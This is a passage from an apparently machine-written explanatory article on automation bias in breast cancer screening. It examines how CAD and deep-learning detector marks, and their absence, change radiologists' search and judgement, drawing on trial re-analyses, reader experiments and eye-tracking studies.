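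The same thing can happen with other medical images. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) compared two dermatologists with two computer models that classified the same skin images. The models failed together more often than usual on the 155 images that both dermatologists got wrong, but they also succeeded together more often. The dermatologists' errors were therefore not a simple guide to whether the models would fail.

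Alberdi and colleagues suggested tuning CAD to be more sensitive to the kinds of cancer that readers tend to miss, even if its overall sensitivity stayed the same. They also suggested adjusting it for each reader. In principle, software that marks 80% of cancers could help more than software that marks 85%, if the 80% included more of the cancers that readers overlook.

However, such tuning would also increase the sensitivity that readers could lose by relying on the marks. If the software becomes better at finding what readers miss without marking more cancers overall, the cancers it leaves unmarked will include more that readers would have found on their own. In the UK trial, readers who stopped finding unmarked cancers would have lost at most 10.7 percentage points of overall sensitivity. If the software's misses had been unrelated to the readers' misses, they could have lost 18.8 points.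 Software that misses different cancers than the reader does is therefore a better second check only if the reader keeps searching as carefully as before.

### Skilled readers and difficult cancers

The trial's average also combined readers of different ability. In *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) re-analysed the data to see whether CAD had helped some readers and hindered others.

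The team measured a cancer's difficulty as the share of readers who missed it without CAD. Of the 60 cancers, 18 had a difficulty of 0 because all 50 readers found them. The average difficulty was 0.24.

They measured a reader's discriminating ability as the share of cancers the reader recalled minus the share of normal cases recalled, again without CAD. For example, someone who recalls 80% of cancers and 20% of normal cases scores 0.6. A perfect reader scores 1, and a reader who recalls women at random scores about 0, however many they recall. The trial's readers scored between 0.37 and 0.76, averaging 0.57.

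The team then used logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, to estimate the chance that a reader of a given ability would recall a cancer of a given difficulty. They fitted one model for reading without CAD and another for reading with it. A computer procedure chose the terms in each model. It started with a constant, tried adding terms such as the cube of the difficulty or difficulty multiplied by ability, and kept a term only if the improvement in fit outweighed a penalty for added complexity.

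The difference between the two models' estimates gave the estimated effect of CAD for each combination of reader and cancer. For a slightly below-average reader (0.51) and a cancer that 28% of readers missed, the estimated chance of recall rose from 66% to 75% with CAD. For the best reader and a cancer that half of the readers missed, it fell from 74% to 51%.

To check the models against the actual decisions, Povyakalo and colleagues divided the readers at an ability of 0.65 and the cancers at a difficulty of 0.5. This gave 44 less discriminating and six highly discriminating readers, and 45 easy and 15 difficult cancers.

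| | 45 easy cancers | 15 difficult cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly marked by the software | 37 (82%) | 4 (27%) |
| Recalled without CAD by the 44 less discriminating readers | 90% | 29% |
| Change with CAD for those 44 readers | +1.6 points | not reported |
| Recalled without CAD by the six most discriminating readers | 92% | 40% |
| Change with CAD for those six readers | not reported | −14.5 points |

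The 95% confidence interval was 0.3 to 2.8 points for the gain and 3.4 to 25.7 points for the loss. The software and the readers had trouble with the same cancers, although this breakdown lists 41 marked cancers and the paper gives 45 elsewhere.

The team concluded that the original trial had found no average effect because gains and losses had cancelled out. The loss was larger in percentage points, but it applied to far fewer readings. The 1.6-point gain amounts to about 32 more recalls in nearly 2,000 readings, and the 14.5-point loss to about 13 fewer in 89. The net gain of about 19 recalls is close to the trial's overall improvement of 0.6 points, so the gains and losses only partly cancelled out.

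Thirteen decisions by six readers are also a small basis for a claim about skilled readers in general. Povyakalo and colleagues called their analysis exploratory and chose the dividing lines after seeing where the modelled gains and losses fell. Choosing the groups this way makes a difference between them look more certain than it is. In the original report of the trial, Taylor and colleagues found no evidence that CAD affected able and less able readers differently.

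Regression to the mean could also explain part of the loss. The six best scorers out of 50 will include some readers who were partly lucky, and lucky readers tend to do worse the next time, with or without CAD. Luck matters most on difficult cancers, because nearly everyone finds the easy ones. Without CAD, the six readers recalled 40% of the difficult cancers, while the average for all 50 was 31%. If the six had no real advantage on these cancers, their rate would be expected to fall to about 31% on a second reading. It fell to about 26%, so luck might explain two-thirds of the drop.

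Povyakalo and colleagues replied that readers' discriminating ability was not significantly correlated with their sensitivity without CAD (P = 0.08), so they did not believe that regression to the mean had much influence. This is a weak defence because a P value of 0.08 from 50 readers does not rule out a correlation. Sensitivity is also one of the two numbers that make up the ability score, so a reader who gets lucky with a few difficult cancers gets a higher score.

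Alberdi and colleagues handled the problem better in their 2008 analysis of individual signs. They calculated the readers' ability and the signs' difficulty from all the readings, with and without CAD, so a lucky session without CAD could not by itself put a reader in the top group and make CAD look harmful. The best 10–20% of readers still did significantly worse with CAD on signs that about half of the readers missed. Their decline is therefore less likely to be purely a statistical accident, although both analyses used data from the same trial.

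But those were signs that the software had correctly marked. In the 2013 analysis, the largest estimated fall was also on correctly marked cancers, from 71% to 28%, for the best reader and a cancer that nearly half of the readers missed. That estimate is very uncertain because it lies at the extreme edge of the data. The largest estimated fall on unmarked cancers was 16 points. When the team compared the six readers' actual decisions separately for marked and unmarked cancers, neither group showed a significant effect. Missing marks may have contributed to the skilled readers' losses, but they cannot explain losses on correctly marked cancers. Alberdi and colleagues suggested that the marks might distract the best readers, or that these readers might learn from the many false marks to be less suspicious of a doubtful area when the software marks it.

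## How marks change search and judgement

A reader who misses an unmarked cancer may never have looked at it, or may have looked, hesitated, and taken the absence of a mark as a sign that the area was harmless. Recall rates cannot distinguish between these errors, because the woman returns to routine screening either way. The difference matters because a reader who overlooked the cancer needs to search more thoroughly, while one who dismissed it needs to give the absence of a mark less weight.

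### Automation bias

Psychologists call it automation bias when people make errors with a computer aid that they would not make without it. Alberdi and colleagues trace the term to a 1998 study by Mosier and colleagues, who divided the errors of pilots in a simulated flight into two groups. An error of commission means following the aid when it is wrong, such as recalling a healthy woman because of a false mark. An error of omission means failing to act on a problem because the aid did not signal it, such as sending a woman home because her cancer had no mark.

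In 1999, Skitka and colleagues found both errors among students doing a simplified flight-monitoring task. Students with a reliable aid did better than students without one, but when the aid sometimes failed, they did worse. The researchers had told the students that the aid could fail and that their other instruments were always right, but many still followed the aid when the instruments contradicted it.

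Mammogram readers have only the images and the marks, with no perfectly accurate instrument to consult, so relying on the software is more reasonable for them than for people who have such an instrument. Skitka's team attributed automation errors to complacency, or reduced vigilance. Moray later objected that calling it complacency blames the operator for what is often the tool's fault. The term "automation bias" describes a pattern of errors but does not explain it. Researchers studying CAD have proposed several explanations, and more than one may apply to the same reader.

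### Less attention to the rest of the image

Marks may draw a reader's eyes and leave less attention for the rest of the image. Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe tested this in 2012 by tracking people's eyes as they searched for a letter T among Ls, with a simulated CAD system marking some of the letters. People who saw marks looked at less of the display than people who didn't, and missed more of the unmarked targets.

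Kunar, Watson and colleagues moved the test to breast images in *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms* (2017). They pasted pictures of real cancers into normal mammograms and used a red box as the mark. Each experiment had 24 participants, none of them radiologists and most in their early twenties. They practised on examples, then usually spent a second or two on each image.

In the experiments with boxes, 60% of the cancers had a box around them, 20% had a box elsewhere in the image and 20% had no box. About a quarter of the normal images had a box. Participants knew that the box would probably contain any cancer present, but that it could be wrong or absent. In some experiments they looked for one particular cancer, and in others for any of four cancers and four benign masses. The table shows how many cancers they missed when 2% of the images contained one.

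| | One known cancer | Any of several masses |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment without boxes | 10.2% | 20.0% |
| Box around the cancer | 5.6% | 3.0% |
| Box somewhere else | 14.8% | 24.4% |
| No box on this image, but boxes on others | 25.8% | 16.3% |

When participants looked for one known cancer, they missed the most cancers on images with no box. They missed two and a half times as many on these images as people who never saw boxes, a statistically significant difference. When they looked for several masses, they missed more cancers on images with a misplaced box than on images with no box. On images with no box, they missed slightly fewer cancers than people in the experiment without boxes. But they also reported masses in 32% of the normal images with no box, compared with 13% in the experiment without boxes, so they may have been more willing to report a mass.

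The time participants took gives some support to the idea of a shorter search. When cancers were rare and participants looked for one known cancer, they spent an average of 0.67 seconds on unmarked normal images in the experiment with boxes, compared with 0.93 seconds on normal images in the experiment without boxes. Practice might explain the difference, because the people with boxes saw 5,000 images rather than 1,000.

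Another experiment had far fewer images, and half of them contained a mass. Participants took 2.3 seconds, compared with 2.1 in the experiment without boxes. Yet they missed 14.6% of the cancers on images without a box and 17.7% of those on images with a box elsewhere, compared with 8.5% in the experiment without boxes. A shorter look at the whole image therefore cannot be the only cause of the extra misses. People may divide the same time differently, or they may see the cancer and decide that it isn't one.

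Rare targets make the problem worse. On images without a box, participants missed 1.7% of the known cancers when half of all images contained one, and 25.8% when 2% did. Kunar and colleagues cite earlier eye-tracking research in which people who missed a rare target had usually stopped searching before their eyes reached it. Stopping early is sensible when there is almost never anything to find, and cancer is even less likely on an image without a box. In the experiment with one known cancer, only 20 of the 3,750 images without a box contained it, or about 0.5%, compared with 2% of all images.

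Radiologists also miss more cancers when cancers are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 cancers and 50 normal cases to the routine work of a hospital screening service over nine months. The 14 radiologists there missed 30% of the cancers. When six of them later read the same 100 cases in one laboratory session, they missed 12%. In the laboratory, all six found seven of the 15 cancers that had been missed in the clinic, and at least one of them found each of the other eight. False alarms were somewhat less common in the clinic (20% against 27%), but the difference was not significant. The clinic and the laboratory differed in more than how common cancer was, but Evans and colleagues argue that the radiologists should have been more motivated in the clinic, where the patients seemed real.

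These findings don't establish how much marks reduce radiologists' search, because radiologists have far more training than the Warwick volunteers and more at stake. Recent eye-tracking does point the same way, though. *Sharper screening AI boosts radiologist accuracy and focus* reports that radiologists with AI marks looked more at the marked regions and less at other areas.

Reduced search also does not explain some of the Warwick results. Participants who reported a mass then judged whether it was cancerous or benign. In the experiment with both rare and common masses, they correctly judged 74% of the cancers they found on images with no box, but only 60% of those they found outside a misplaced box. They had already found these cancers, so the box must have affected their judgement as well as their search. The same laboratory later reported a similar result in *Framing the fallibility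 of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, but noted that the effect had not appeared in all of its experiments.

### A missing mark as evidence

A reader who has noticed something doubtful may treat a missing mark as evidence that it is harmless. Some evidence about this comes from the UK trial's paper forms, on which readers graded how suspicious each finding was from 1 to 5. In their handbook chapter, Alberdi and colleagues report analysing 5,839 forms, close to the 5,900 that 50 readers would complete if each read 59 cancers twice. Their 2008 paper gives 2,889, which may count each pair of readings once.

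With CAD, readers graded unmarked signs of cancer as suspicious less often and were 4.7 percentage points less likely to draw them at all. The drop in drawing suggests that readers overlooked some signs, because if missing marks had only led them to give lower grades to signs they noticed, they might still have drawn those signs and graded them 1 or 2. But a reader who notices an area and decides it is normal has little reason to draw it, so the forms cannot fully distinguish overlooked signs from dismissed ones.

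On the forms, readers rated many signs as more suspicious when the signs were marked, even though they had already considered the same signs without a mark. Alberdi and colleagues concluded that readers were using the marks partly for diagnosis, although the manufacturer meant them only to direct attention.

Mark Hartswood and colleagues saw this happen when they watched readers using CAD. One reader, looking at a marked area in a dense breast, said that "without the prompt I'd probably let it go", but would now probably recall the woman. At other times, readers gave the absence of a mark as a reason not to recall. These observations confirm that readers reason this way, but don't show how often this reasoning leads to a missed cancer.

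How much a missing mark should reassure a reader depends on how often the software leaves cancers and benign findings unmarked. Let *p* be the chance that a finding is cancer before the reader checks for a mark. Let *s* be the share of such cancers that the software marks, and *u* the share of such benign findings that it leaves unmarked. Bayes' rule then gives the chance of cancer when there is no mark:

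chance of cancer = *p*(1 − *s*) / [*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)*u*]

In an invented set of 1,000 doubtful findings, each with a 30% chance of being cancer, there would be 300 cancers and 700 benign findings. The software in this example leaves 70% of the benign findings (490) unmarked. The table compares software that marks 90% of the cancers with software that marks 27%.

| | Marks 90% of such cancers | Marks 27% of such cancers |
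|---|---|---|
| Cancers without a mark | 30 | 219 |
| Benign findings without a mark | 490 | 490 |
| Chance of cancer if there is no mark | 6% | 31% |
| Chance of cancer if there is a mark | 56% | 28% |

With the more sensitive software, the chance that a finding is cancer falls from 30% to 6% if the software leaves it unmarked. With the less sensitive software, the chance stays at about 30% with or without a mark, because the software leaves cancers and benign findings unmarked almost equally often.

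The ImageChecker's reported sensitivity was up to 90%, but in the UK trial it marked only 4 of the 15 most difficult cancers (27%). That 90% comes mostly from cancers that are easy to see, which readers seldom need help deciding about. A reader who applies the overall figure to a difficult finding will be far too reassured.

Suppose the software marks 90% of the cancers in one group of 225 and 27% of those in another group of 75, which together make up the 300 invented cancers. The groups contain different types of cancer, but the reader can't tell them apart. About 77 cancers and 490 benign findings will have no mark. A reader who dismisses every unmarked finding will be right 86% of the time, so the habit will seem sound. But about 55 of the 77 dismissed cancers will be from the second group, which makes up only a quarter of all the cancers.

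Experience may not correct this habit. Alberdi and colleagues argue that readers learn from daily use that the software can fail but is usually right. Readers most easily notice its failures on cancers they spotted themselves, where they needed the marks least. When both the reader and the software miss a cancer, nobody finds out until the woman develops symptoms or returns for another screen, which in the UK can be three years later.

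Missing marks carry useful information, so ignoring them altogether would not be ideal. Readers may also be unable to ignore them. Much of their skill consists of recognising patterns without being able to state the rules, and Alberdi's team suggested that experts could come to rely on missing marks without realising it. A written warning doesn't help readers who do this, because they believe they are already following it.

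Readers with CAD also recalled fewer of the correctly marked cancers in the 60-case set, so treating a missing mark as evidence against cancer cannot fully explain the results.

### Expecting a second check

CAD could also change a reader's decisions before any marks appear. For example, a reader who sees a vague density in one breast might, without CAD, recall the woman to be safe. With CAD, the same reader might provisionally decide against recall, because a mark will probably appear if the density matters, and then keep to that decision when no mark appears.

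Alberdi and colleagues offered this as a conjecture. The reader in the example followed the manufacturer's instructions and never changed a decision from recall to no recall because a mark was missing. Yet the woman would have had further tests if the centre had not used CAD. Forbidding readers to withdraw a recall would not prevent this, because the reader never decided to recall her.

Expecting a second check might also make the first search less thorough. In *Is there a safety-net effect with computer-aided detection (CAD)?*, Du-Crow, Warren and colleagues (2019) tested this with 52 people who were not mammogram readers. Each searched 100 synthetic images for clusters of calcifications, with and without CAD. With CAD, they searched each image unaided and then again with the marks showing, as radiologists are supposed to do. The team tracked the eye movements of 48 of them.

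Before the marks appeared, participants covered significantly less of the image than they did when no marks were coming. The marks cannot have caused this by drawing their eyes, since none were on the screen yet. Participants found more of the marked clusters with CAD, but their detection of unmarked clusters did not differ significantly with and without it (P = 0.38).

Participants searched less thoroughly during their first search, but they did not detectably miss more unmarked targets. They may have made up for it during the second search, or the areas they skipped may have been unlikely places for a cluster. The result doesn't rule out a modest increase in misses. The experiment measured how much of the image people searched, so it doesn't show whether they became stricter about what they reported.

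Signal detection theory can be used to measure that strictness. It assumes that each case gives the reader an impression on a scale of suspicion. The impressions from normal cases form one bell curve, and those from cancers form an overlapping curve further up the scale. The distance between the centres of the curves, in standard deviations, is called *d′* ("d-prime"). It measures how well the reader can tell cancers from normal cases. A reader with a *d′* of zero cannot tell them apart at all.

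The reader recalls every woman whose case falls above some point on the scale. The criterion, *c*, is the position of that point relative to the midpoint between the two curves. A positive value means that the reader demands more than a neutral amount of suspicion, so a higher *c* means fewer recalls of women with and without cancer. Both measures come from the share of cancers recalled (*H*) and the share of normal cases recalled (*F*):

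*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

The function *z* converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve. For example, *z* is 0 for 50% and about −1.64 for 5%.

In the 60-case set, readers with CAD recalled 21% of the unmarked cancers and 6% of the unmarked normal cases. The corresponding z-scores are −0.806 and −1.555, so *d′* is 0.75 and *c* is 1.18. A separate group of readers without CAD recalled 46% and 12% of these cases, respectively, which gives a *d′* of 1.07 and a *c* of 0.64. The table also gives *d′* and *c* for the cases the software had marked.

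| Cases compared | *d′* with CAD | *d′* without CAD | *c* with CAD | *c* without CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers and normal cases with no marks | 0.75 | 1.07 | 1.18 | 0.64 |
| Cancers with marks only elsewhere, and marked normal cases | 1.48 | 1.54 | 0.66 | 0.36 |
| Correctly marked cancers, and marked normal cases | 2.28 | 2.41 | 0.26 | −0.08 |

Readers with CAD were stricter throughout. On cases with marks, their criterion was about 0.3 higher than that of readers without CAD, whether or not the cancer itself was marked. They may have been stricter because they expected the software to catch problems, but the two groups may also have differed from the start.

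On cases with no marks at all, the criterion was higher by 0.54. The extra strictness would be expected if readers also treated an unmarked image as evidence of a healthy breast. *d′* fell too, so these readers were worse at telling cancers from normal cases. If *d′* had stayed at 1.07 while the readers became strict enough to recall only 6% of the normal cases, they would have recalled about 32% of the cancers. By this estimate, the stricter threshold accounts for about 14 percentage points of the drop in cancers recalled from 46% to 21%, and poorer discrimination accounts for the other 11.

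For cancers with marks only elsewhere, *d′* hardly changed. This does not fit well with the idea that false marks distract readers from the real cancer, because distraction should have made them worse at telling these cases from normal ones. But all of these figures pool readers with different thresholds, and they come from only nine to eleven cancers in each category. The calculation also assumes that the two bell curves are equally wide.

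Readers in other experiments did not become stricter in general. In the UK trial, the same readers had almost the same specificity with and without CAD. If they had been relying on a second check, they should have recalled noticeably fewer healthy women. The Warwick volunteers became less strict. In the experiment with one known cancer, they missed more cancers on images without a box than people who never saw boxes, but they also raised more false alarms on those images (2.0% against 0.2%), whereas a stricter threshold would have produced fewer. In the 19-radiologist study with interval cancers, every radiologist recalled more women with CAD.

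The disagreement may be partly due to when readers saw the marks. Readers can be less careful in a first, unaided decision because they expect the marks to serve as a check only if the marks appear afterwards. The Warwick volunteers saw each box at the same time as the image, so they made no unaided first decision. Showing marks from the start may instead change how a reader searches, as *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* suggests for chest X-rays.

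### When most marks are false

Nearly all marks in screening are false, and this may worsen the other problems. In the 2001 Pittsburgh experiment, radiologists missed more of the 47 unmarked abnormalities when the images averaged two false marks each instead of 0.5.

Part of the harm may come from the time and attention that false marks take up. Using the UK trial's forms, Alberdi and colleagues found that readers drew a harmless area 12.3 percentage points more often when they could see a false mark on it, and graded it as suspicious 4.9 points more often. For correctly marked cancer areas, both increases were 2.8 points. A reader who has to examine and dismiss several harmless areas may have less patience left for the rest of the image. Schwartz, Hillis and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation time for screening mammography*, cite an earlier paper in which radiologists took longer over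 mammograms with more marks, but their own impression was that this did not happen in ordinary work.

Several obviously false marks can also lead a reader to dismiss a correct mark that appears with them. AHRQ PSNet's *Clinically missed cancer* (2015), a summary of a study by Nishikawa and colleagues, reports that radiologists ignored more than two-thirds of the software's prompts. Such dismissals could help explain why CAD sometimes makes readers worse on correctly marked cancers, but they have no direct bearing on unmarked ones.

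Alberdi's team also proposed that when most marks are false, readers learn little from a mark and more from its absence. Readers who are used to discounting marks may therefore pay more attention when one is missing.

The invented findings from before show that this argument is partly right but could mislead a reader. If the software's sensitivity stays at 90% but it leaves only 30% of the benign findings unmarked, instead of 70%, a mark raises the chance of cancer from 30% to 36%, instead of 56%. A missing mark lowers it to 12.5%, instead of 6%. The missing mark is now more informative than the mark, but it is less reassuring than before, because the same number of unmarked cancers makes up a larger share of the unmarked findings.

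If the software marks nearly everything, a reader is justified in thinking an unmarked area is exceptionally safe only if the extra marks also catch many more cancers. A reader could easily overlook that condition. No study described here asked readers how safe they thought an unmarked area was at different false-mark rates, so we don't know whether they make this mistake.

False marks cannot fully explain why readers miss unmarked cancers. In the Warwick experiments, three-quarters of the normal images had no box, yet when participants searched for one known cancer, they missed it most often on images without a box. In the 60-case set, 18 of the 30 normal cases had no marks, and some readers said the marks were less distracting than before.

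### Measurements that separate the explanations

Alberdi and colleagues acknowledged that research had not established which of these causes mattered most. Each cause would increase the number of missed cancers, so that number alone cannot distinguish between them. The table lists measurements that would differ depending on the cause.

| Explanation | What to measure | Result that would support it |
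|---|---|---|
| Marks draw attention away | Eye movements after the marks appear | Readers look at unmarked cancers less often or more briefly than they do without CAD |
| A missing mark counts as evidence | Ratings of the same finding before and after the marks appear | Readers lower their rating of findings that turn out to have no mark |
| Readers relax because a check is coming | Decisions made before the marks appear, compared with decisions when no marks are coming | Readers recall fewer women with and without cancer while they wait for the marks |
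| False marks make things worse | Recalls of the same unmarked cancers with different numbers of false marks elsewhere | Readers miss more of them as false marks increase |

Eye tracking can show that a reader never searched the area around a cancer. If the reader did look at the cancer, eye tracking can't show whether they failed to notice it or noticed it and judged it harmless. Ratings recorded before the marks appear are better evidence of what the reader had noticed. Asking for these ratings may make readers more careful, so the sessions without CAD should require them too.

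Signal detection measures can help separate the effects of expecting marks from the effects of seeing none. Readers who relax in advance should have a higher criterion on every case, meaning they need more evidence to call it suspicious, because they don't yet know which cases will have marks. If readers instead treat missing marks as evidence, their criterion should be higher only where marks are missing, and only after the software has shown its results. To test this, researchers would need many normal cases as well as cancers, and the same readers would have to work with and without CAD in separate sessions, in random order.

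A cleaner experiment than the Pittsburgh one would leave the same cancers unmarked in every condition and change only the false marks. It should also include cancers on images with no marks at all. No marks can distract the reader on these images, so any drop in detection must come from what the reader expects of the software or infers from the absence of marks.

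## Reader studies with deep-learning detectors

Most of the experiments described so far used mammography software from around 2000, or red boxes that stood in for its marks. Deep-learning detectors raise far fewer false alarms than that software and show readers how suspicious each marked area is. They still leave some cancers unmarked. In 2026, a team at the University of Nottingham reported that experienced readers using such a detector found only slightly more than half as many of these unmarked cancers as they did without it.

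### What changed in the software

The ImageChecker searched for features its designers had chosen, whereas a deep-learning detector learns from examples which patterns are associated with cancer. Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026) tested one such detector, Transpara 1.7, in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. Its maker had trained it on more than 200,000 mammograms, including over 10,000 with proven cancers.

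Transpara gives each suspicious area a score from 1 to 100 and each examination a score from 1 to 10. An area that scores 60 or more puts the examination in the top group. Lunit Insight MMG, a South Korean product, scores areas from 0 to 100, and its maker advises treating anything above 10 as suspicious. The scores are not probabilities. The Milan radiologist Pesapane points out in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that a score of 87 does not mean an 87% chance of cancer.

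The clearest improvement is in false alarms. Lehnen and colleagues ran Transpara on the mammograms of 15,356 women in the German screening programme. It gave the top score to 1,223 of them, including about 7% of the women without cancer. By comparison, the ImageChecker at its middle threshold put at least one mark on 65% of normal cases. The real gap is smaller, because Transpara also marks some areas that score too low to put a woman in the top group.

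Most alarms are still false. In the German study, 92% of the women with a top score had no cancer. *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)* reports a figure slightly under 90% for the 5% of mammograms with the highest scores, and calcifications were the most common finding in these false alarms. But readers now see alarms much less often, and a case usually has none.

Whether sensitivity has improved is less clear. Transpara gave its top score to 102 of the 115 cancers in the German study (89%), while the average radiologist found 76.5%. AuntMinnie's *AI-CAD could improve breast cancer detection* reported a sensitivity of 89.9% and a specificity of 94.3% in another study. Hologic reported similar sensitivity for the ImageChecker, but only at settings that marked at least half of all normal cases. AuntMinnieEurope reported that radiologists at a screening unit in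 Derby, England, found that AI recalled more women than human readers did and missed significantly more cancers.

### Cancers that current detectors leave unmarked

Ok Hee Woo and colleagues at Korea University ran Lunit's software on mammograms from 1,082 women with 1,097 invasive cancers. Yee reported in *Particular breast cancer features contribute to AI-mammography misses* that the software failed to correctly locate 154 of the cancers, or 14%. Three radiologists who did not know which cancers the software had missed judged 95 of the 154 visible enough to act on.

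The researchers then looked at why the software had missed those 95. Dense breast tissue accounted for 56, and 22 lay outside the usual zones of breast tissue. Another 12 appeared as architectural distortion, where the tissue looks pulled out of shape, and five as calcifications too hazy to have a clear form. One of the women, aged 42, had a 1.1-centimetre mass with spikes radiating from it. All three radiologists called it suspicious, but the software scored it too low to mark.

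The miss rate also varied by tumour type. The software missed 17.2% of luminal cancers, which have hormone receptors and make up most breast cancers, and 14.5% of triple-negative cancers, which lack the three receptors that common drugs target. It missed only 9% of cancers driven by the HER2 protein, which often contain calcifications. Hall (2025) added in *New Study Examines Key Factors with False Negatives on AI Mammography Analysis* that women whose cancers the software missed were on average about five years younger than the others (49.7 against 55.1).

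Radiologists had also missed about a third of the 154 cancers, team member Sung Eun Song said in *How Well Does AI Detect Invasive Breast Cancers?*, an article from the Radiological Society of North America. They had found the rest, roughly 9% of all the cancers, and these could be missed if readers relied on the software's marks. The 9% may not apply to ordinary screening. More than 70% of the women had dense breasts, which makes detection harder, while over 40% of the cases were in the most suspicious reporting category, which makes it easier.

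In the German study, 13 of the 115 cancers fell below Transpara's top score. The published list of these cancers shows that the software still marked eight of them, which would have given a reader some help. The other five, 4% of all the cancers, had no mark. One of the five women did have a top score, but for a finding in her other breast.

Three of the five unmarked cancers were triple-negative, a type that tends to grow fast. All three appeared as masses without calcifications or distortion. The radiologists found them without seeing the software's results, so the study doesn't show whether they would have found them after seeing a low score. A low score might lead radiologists to miss a cancer, which Lehnen and colleagues give as one reason to hide the software's results during the first readings. The 4% is probably too low, because the follow-up was too short to find interval cancers.

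Software does worse on interval cancers. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* covers 46 of them, all screened with tomosynthesis, a form of mammography that images the breast in thin slices. The AI rated 19 of the mammograms as low risk and gave 17 its top score. Reviewers found no sign of cancer on 12 of the 19 low-risk mammograms, even in hindsight. The other seven showed at least a slight sign that a careful reader might have noticed.

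Small size is the most consistent feature of the cancers that AI misses. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* (van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 cancers that Lunit's software had missed with 11 that human readers had missed. The median size was 9 millimetres for the software's misses and 21 for the readers'. But radiologists miss small cancers too. In the German study, the average radiologist found 28 of the 39 invasive cancers of up to a centimetre, while Transpara gave its top score to 36.

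The two products also seem to differ on architectural distortion. It was one reason Lunit missed cancers in Korea, but Transpara caught 33 of 36 cancers with this feature in Germany, nine more than the average radiologist. In an editorial on the Korean study, Lisa Mullen of Johns Hopkins University wrote that radiologists need to know what the software could miss. A list of one product's weak points may be wrong for another product, or for the next version of the same one.

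### Experiments with wrong suggestions

A 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues drew attention to automation bias with newer software. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* reports that 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each a BI-RADS category, the standard scale for reporting how suspicious a mammogram looks. They saw a suggested category next to each mammogram, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. The researchers had made 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

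Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category almost 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and less than 20% of the time when it was wrong. The most experienced radiologists chose correctly 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% of the time when it was wrong. These gaps include both the benefit of correct suggestions and the harm from wrong ones, so they are larger than the harm alone.

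Filippo Pesapane and colleagues better separated the AI's influence from the difficulty of the case in 2026. Six radiologists read 200 examinations, and the researchers shifted 30% of the AI's categories by one step without telling them. In half of the altered cases, the radiologists made their own decision before they saw the AI's category. They then abandoned a correct first reading for the AI's wrong one in 61 of 180 cases (34%), according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. When they saw the wrong category first, they followed it in 65 of 180 (36%). Some of those 65 errors might have happened anyway, but case difficulty can't explain the 61 reversals, because the radiologists had first read those cases correctly.

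Readers have to accept or reject a wrong category because it is an explicit claim, but they may not notice a missing mark. The Dratsch and Pesapane experiments therefore show that radiologists give a lot of weight to explicit AI output, but not how they respond when the AI marks nothing.

### Fourteen cancers that the AI missed

Adnan Taib, Yan Chen and colleagues at the University of Nottingham tested that directly. They presented the experiment in the conference abstract *Automation bias in action* and published the full study in *Radiology* in July 2026. Ten readers from the UK's national breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases while a camera tracked their eyes. They first worked without AI, then six weeks later read the same cases with Lunit's software, which marked every area that scored 10 or more.

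The team chose the cases so that the software was wrong about nearly half of them. It had missed 14 of the 40 cancers and falsely marked 14 of the 20 normal cases.

| Measure | Cases | Without AI | With AI | P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reader sensitivity | 14 missed cancers | 71% | 39% | 0.002 |
| Median reader specificity | 14 falsely marked normal cases | 21% | 39% | 0.004 |
| Fixations per second | 14 missed cancers | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.03 |
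| Length of a fixation | 14 falsely marked normal cases | 0.56 seconds | 0.54 seconds | below 0.01 |

The typical reader found ten of the 14 missed cancers without AI, but only five or six with it. The P value suggests that every reader found fewer with AI. It comes from a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the changes between the two rounds. With ten readers, the lowest P value that an exact version of the test can produce is 2 in 1,024, or 0.002, and only if all ten readers change in the same direction.

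The 14 cancers don't seem to have been unusually easy, either. The readers' unaided sensitivity was 71%, close to the two-thirds of AI-missed cancers that radiologists found in the Korean study. Unaided readers in the older experiments found only 37% to 57% of unmarked cancers, so sensitivity had less room to fall in those experiments than in this one.

AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* and Pesapane's article place the shorter fixations on the missed cancers, but the abstract places them on the falsely marked normal cases. The Radiology paper evidently matches the abstract, because *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes a passage from the paper about a "quicker, more superficial review" of false marks. On the missed cancers, readers had fewer fixations per second. Correct marks and correctly unmarked cases did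 not change how readers looked at the images.

Taib and colleagues concluded that readers had searched less when the software failed to mark the right area, and had overlooked cancers as a result. The eye-tracking figures only weakly support this. Readers spent a median of 25 seconds on cases with no marks, so a fall from 0.47 to 0.44 fixations per second means about 11 fixations instead of 12. One fewer could matter if it would have landed on the cancer, but a rate for the whole case doesn't show where readers looked. Readers could instead have looked at the cancers as before and judged them harmless because the software hadn't marked them.

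### What else could have lowered the figure

All ten readers worked without AI first, so the effect of AI can't be separated from the effect of anything else that changed between the rounds. The readers may have become less willing to recall women for some other reason, which could explain the rise in specificity.

The size of that shift can be estimated in the same way as for Alberdi and colleagues' 60-case set. The typical reader recalled 11 of the 14 women with false marks when reading without AI and eight or nine when reading with it, so the odds of recall with AI were about 0.42 times the odds without it. If the odds had fallen by the same factor for the missed cancers, sensitivity would have dropped from 71% to about 51%, but it dropped to 39%. By this rough estimate, a general move towards fewer recalls could account for about 20 points of the 32-point drop, and something specific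 to the missed cancers for the other 12.

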